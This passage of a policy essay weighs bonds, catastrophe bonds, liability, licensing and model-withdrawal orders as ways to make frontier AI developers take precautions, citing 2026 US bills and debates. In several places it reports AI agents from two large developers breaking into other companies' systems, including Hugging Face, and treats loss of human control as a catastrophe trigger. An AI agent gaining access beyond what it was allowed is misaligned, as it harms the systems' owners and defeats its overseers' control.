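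However, this works only if the authority discovers the breach before it returns the bond. The European Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the example developer had to post a new $1.2 billion bond every year and leave each one in place for five years, it would have $6 billion tied up by the fifth year, at a cost of $300 million a year.

The better solution is to return the bond only once the developer proves that it took the precautions. An outside evaluator could confirm that the tests took place and that the model's security met the required standard. If this made the company almost certain to lose its bond after a breach, a bond of slightly more than $600 million would be enough, and it would cost about $30 million a year. Costanza and Perrings' burden of proof is much more reasonable here, since a developer can prove that it ran a test even though it can't prove that its model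 will never do harm. The evaluator could still miss a careless test, especially if the developer chose and paid the evaluator.

Unlike a fine, a bond costs a company money even if it obeys the rules. For a rich developer that would pay its fines anyway, $60 million a year is a high price for faster collection. Bonds are most useful for companies that might not be able to pay later, but those companies are also the least able to afford them.

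### Oil and gas producers in Texas

The best evidence on such requirements comes from Texas. Old oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater unless someone plugs them, and a small producer can go bankrupt instead of paying for the work. A 2001 law required producers to buy cover for environmental damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. The price depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

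Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly license, so the law affected some earlier than others. Large producers could already pay for most damage. If small producers had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, the law should have changed their behavior most.

Small producers' environmental record improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rest was expensive and may have done more harm than good.

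These results fit Shavell's model. The study is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of large and small companies, because it follows both through a change in the law. But plugging a well is a routine job that an inspector can check. A surety would know much less about what an AI accident would cost or how to prevent one.

### Bonds that are too small or exist only on paper

Even in Texas, the bonds don't cover the full cost of abandoned wells. Their size depends on how many wells a company operates, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. Thirty-one companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year during the pandemic, and a group that monitors the state's oil regulator warned that taxpayers would have to pay to plug their wells. A bond can therefore make companies more careful and still leave the public with a large bill.

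The federal government did worse. It set the minimum bond for a single oil and gas lease on public land at $10,000 in 1960 and did not raise it until 2024. By then, inflation had removed about nine-tenths of its value.

Regulators keep bonds small partly because requiring full cover could put many companies out of business. Boyd cites a government study of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal companies, 37 of which had estimated obligations greater than their net worth. Boyd still defends bonds as a great improvement on no security, but finds that some programs require too little or accept security that is too weak.

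The coal industry shows the danger of letting companies guarantee their own cleanup. Several states accepted large mining companies' promises to restore their land without requiring an outside guarantee. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy had all made such promises when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. DeSmog's *As Fracking Companies Face Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019) predicted that shale oil and gas companies would also use bankruptcy to escape environmental costs. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," says a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), describing the usual result.

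The leading AI developers could easily pass a test of wealth today, but perhaps not after a disaster, when the authority would need the money. A law on AI bonds should therefore require cash or a guarantee from a financially strong third party.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Most of the few proposals for AI bonds concern catastrophe bonds, where investors put up the money instead of the developer. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) calls financial approaches to AI disasters "strikingly under-discussed" compared with regulation and technical safety research. The closest proposal to a deposit may be the government fee Trout suggests, which developers would pay in advance but not get back.

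AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes one possible bond, in which investors would place money with a company created to hold it and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another 8 to 12% for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14% a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Regulators could make the cover a condition of a licence.

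Each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent safety index, so that careful companies paid less. But if the example developer paid $10 million a year, even a 100% discount would cover only a sixtieth of the cost of its precautions.

Larger bonds could have a strong effect, because investors charge several times the loss they expect. The example developer's precautions reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 9 in 10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. If investors charged five to seven times the expected loss, the precautions would cut the developer's payment by 0.45 to 0.63% of the bond's value. The precautions would then pay for themselves with roughly $90 billion to $120 billion of cover, instead of $607 billion at a fair price. That is still many times the market that AI Frontiers hopes for, and the effect depends on investors being able to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a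 1 in 10,000 chance.

The definition of a disaster also affects the incentive:

- **A court award** identifies who was responsible, but victims and investors may wait years for it.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the actual harm.
- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but make careful developers share the cost of careless ones.

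AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, with a measurable event moving the money into escrow and a court deciding whether to release it.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) favors catastrophe bonds because they provide money quickly after a disaster and spread losses beyond the insurance industry. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more cautious. An insurer can use the same money to back many policies because the policies are unlikely to all produce claims at once, but a catastrophe bond needs a dollar set aside for every dollar of cover. This makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors also know much less than developers about the risk, so someone still has to set standards and inspect the companies.

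AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk was probably higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors found the terms too vague, or did not want to lose money on a bond just as their technology shares collapsed. The bonds' price would also reveal little about the risk of human extinction, because investors have no reason to charge extra for a disaster that nobody would survive.

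### Start-ups and open-weight models

Requiring every developer to post a $1.2 billion bond would keep almost all start-ups out of the market. For a start-up with €50 million in revenue, a surety's premium of 1 to 5% of the bond would take between a fifth of its revenue and all of it. The surety might also refuse to issue the bond, or demand most of the money as security. Mooney and Gerard note that small coal mines had trouble obtaining bonds after the United States began to require them.

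Basing the bond on revenue would help start-ups but would require almost nothing from a company with billions in funding and no sales. It would be better to base the bond on what the developer could save by breaking the rule. If a start-up's required tests cost $2 million and it had a 50% chance of being caught skipping them, a $4 million bond would be enough to offset the savings and would cost the start-up about $200,000 a year.

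In Texas, moving production to larger companies probably reduced pollution because those companies had better records. There is less reason to expect that benefit in AI, because the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 came from two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bonds would also be harder to use for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mooney and Gerard recommend that the makers of genetically modified seeds post bonds, since these makers are few and have more money than farmers, and suggest that genetic tests could show whose seed caused the damage. An AI developer would find it much harder to answer for strangers who had modified its model, and investigators might not be able to tell which model a criminal had used. If the developer could lose its bond whenever a user caused harm, it might have to leave the money in place forever.

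A bond for testing before release would work for open-weight models too. An evaluator could confirm that the developer had done the required tests, and the authority could return the bond when the model came out. But Perrings' method of raising the bond as new evidence arrives would have little effect after release, because the developer could no longer withdraw the model. An open-weight developer should therefore have to complete more of its testing before release.

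## When must direct rules replace payments?

The need for a direct prohibition is clearest when the harm far exceeds the developer's assets, or when a breach is worth more to the company than the largest fine. A prohibition doesn't depend on what the company can pay. If a regulator is to return a developer's bond after required tests, the law must specify those tests. The regulator could then also forbid the developer to release the model until it has run the tests.

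### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before it. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability. But a company needs a reason to use what it knows, and the example developer would bear only 6% of a $1 trillion loss. Developers may also know less than officials assume. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

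The company's limited assets are therefore one reason to prefer rules, and its chance of escaping a lawsuit is another. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil warned an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. If victims of the catastrophe had a 50% chance of winning their case, the precautions would save the example developer only $27 million a year instead of $54 million.

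Liability usually costs less to administer than direct rules, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. This probably matters less for AI, because there are so few leading developers. The example developer's precautions leave society $300 million a year better off, so the rule would be worth having even if supervising this one company cost almost that much.

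The working-paper version, Shavell (1983), concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment, and leave the typical subjects of accident law mainly to liability. The same AI developer can create both kinds of risk. A court can make it compensate a customer for a chatbot's bad tax advice, but it could not pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start. Legislators could therefore leave a developer's smaller harms to the courts and write rules for the largest ones.

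### Using rules and liability together

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argues that combining safety rules with liability can work better than using either alone, because negligence law by itself can lead a company to take too much or too little care when it is uncertain how a court will judge it. Economists used to treat the two as substitutes.

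Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of damage, which the example developer could pay. The company can choose between three sets of precautions, but it doesn't know which of them a court would consider careful enough:

| Yearly cost of precautions | Yearly chance of the accident | Chance that a court finds the company careless | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
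| $40 million | 0.6% | 50% | $100 million | $160 million |
| $60 million | 0.45% | 50% | $105 million | $150 million |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 10% | $104 million | $140 million |

The $100 million set is best for society, but the company saves money by choosing the cheapest set and hoping for a lenient court. If a rule requires it to spend at least $60 million, its cheapest remaining choice is to spend $100 million. The rule can therefore require less spending than it would have to without lawsuits, which is Kolstad and colleagues' main practical conclusion. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the proof, which needed a further assumption.

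*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar result for harms that money cannot fully compensate for, such as death, when potential victims can influence their exposure. The result applies to a hospital deciding whether to connect its systems to an AI agent, but hardly to a person in a pandemic, who has little control over their exposure.

The trillion-dollar catastrophe would need a demanding rule. Liability gives the example developer an incentive worth only $54 million a year to take precautions that cost $600 million, so the rule would have to require nearly all of them.

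### Sanctions that do not depend on assets

An order to withdraw a model works even against a company with no money, and it can remove the danger as well as punish the breach. The next table compares such sanctions with the example developer's largest EU fine, $1.2 billion. It assumes that a quarter of the developer's revenue comes from the EU and that a new model would bring in $10 billion a year.

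| Sanction | Revenue lost | Compared with the fine | What could make the threat empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing all models worldwide for 45 days | $4.9 billion | Four times as much | Customers and governments depend on the models |
| Withdrawing all models from the EU for 45 days | $1.2 billion | About the same | Pressure from customers or the US government |
| Refusing a license for the new model for three months | $2.5 billion | Twice as much | The authority has never refused anyone |
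| Barring the chief executive from the industry | Probably little | Much less | The chief executive is already rich |

These figures overstate the loss if the developer can cut its computing costs in the meantime. Even so, after 11 days of complete withdrawal, the developer has lost revenue equal to the maximum fine.

The more useful a model becomes, the harder it is for a government to withdraw it. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the White House saw Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity, and was moving towards working with it again after months of legal battles between the company and the Pentagon. A developer might reasonably doubt that a government would switch off a model its own agencies needed. The threat of withdrawal is more believable before release, when nobody relies on the model, and is useless against an open-weight model that thousands of people have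 downloaded.

The European Commission can use interim measures under Article 5(3) of its procedural regulation to keep a model off the market. It needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission doesn't have to wait for harm or prove the breach as fully as it would for a fine.

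If the only consequence of ignoring the order is another fine of up to 3% of turnover, a developer with a $5 billion release at stake could still profit by ignoring it. But cloud providers and business customers would probably refuse to handle a banned model, which may matter more than the fine.

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a more direct approach in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill proposed in July 2026. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful disobedience would be a crime. The criminal penalty matters because the example developer earns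 about $110 million a day and could easily pay a daily $10 million fine to keep selling.

Under licensing, a developer has to show that it has taken the precautions before it may release a model. The wait for a decision delays careful companies too. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers instead of developers. For the very largest developers, a verifier would judge whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak because a valuable enough model could pass even if its developer skipped precautions worth taking. If the example developer's model were worth $10 billion a year to society, it would pass without any precautions, because the expected harm is only $1 billion.

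Personal sanctions target the people who make the decision. A manager can't pay for a catastrophe any more than the company can, but can be barred from the industry or sent to prison. Disqualification is likely to deter salaried managers more than founders. If an early release would add $50 million to the value of a founder's shares, and the chance of a ban is 10%, the ban deters only a founder who values staying in the industry at more than $500 million. Prison is a stronger threat, but prosecutors have to prove who knew what. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that each developer name the officer mainly accountable for its safety plan. That would make it harder for managers to blame one another, although a company could give the job to someone with little power over releases.

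### Lawsuits or new rules?

American politicians have argued for years over whether AI needs new rules or whether lawsuits are enough, and the dispute intensified again in September 2026. *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Bessent saw this as a step towards regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, said that companies demanding their preferred regulations before they would slow down would look like blackmail. Bessent also refused to let the government become a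 "liability shield" for the laboratories, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

Bessent and Sacks make a good case for liability when developers can afford the damage from an accident. The government doesn't have to know which precautions work, and a careless company pays for its own mistakes. But liability can't guarantee safety against a loss many times larger than the company's worth, and current law may not make the company liable at all. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough. Courts have rarely had to decide how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who used the model. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose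 incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Two proposals would make lawsuits easier to win. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking ability, and a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's strict liability would remove much of the doubt about who has to pay, but it would not increase the amount a company is able to pay. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks on the day of Trahan's announcement.

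In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accuses Sacks and others of treating a sound argument for liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that commercial aviation has both. Campaign groups went further in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, since companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they like.

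Senate negotiators had been discussing something similar. Their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

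Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election unless the parties reached an agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Anthropic then proposed its own bill to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributes these thresholds to a Politico report. Anthropic would not say how lawmakers had responded, and the administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. In December, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New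 Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee and that members were preparing for the new Congress in January.

The damage thresholds are low, since most leading developers could pay $1 billion. The word "imminently" is much more restrictive. A model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster is hardly an imminent threat, so the government probably couldn't block the example developer's model under Anthropic's bill or the FRONTIER Act. A duty of care could cover such a model, because it applies every year, not only in an emergency.

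### Mistakes, capture, delay and lost benefits

Officials with the power to block models will sometimes block safe ones. Suppose again that the example developer's model is worth $10 billion a year to society. A 90-day ban would then cost society about $2.5 billion, while the expected harm from leaving the model in use without precautions for those 90 days is $250 million. The ban would be worth its cost only if the chance of disaster in that period were above 1 in 400. For most breaches, an order to take the missing precautions is therefore better than a long ban.

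The FRONTIER Act tries to limit mistakes by making orders expire and letting the developer demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. As another safeguard, Anthropic suggests letting an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger. This would prevent some arbitrary bans, but the agency would also have to allow a model it believed to be dangerous if a qualified evaluator disagreed.

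In a 2023 hearing that Marcus quotes, Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and he suggested letting people sue instead. The risk is real, and a bill drafted by a company it would regulate does little to reduce that risk. But companies lobby over liability too. Wright notes that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Legislators can also make this kind of capture harder. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers so that companies can't pick the most lenient one, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

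Marcus told Hawley in 2023 that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether Congress was any faster, and the stalled talks of 2026 suggest it may not be. Even after a law passes, officials need time to write detailed rules, and the models may have changed by the time they finish. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the main rules. A legislature could avoid some of this delay by putting a few well-understood duties, such as protecting models against theft, in the law itself and leaving the details of testing to an agency that can revise them.
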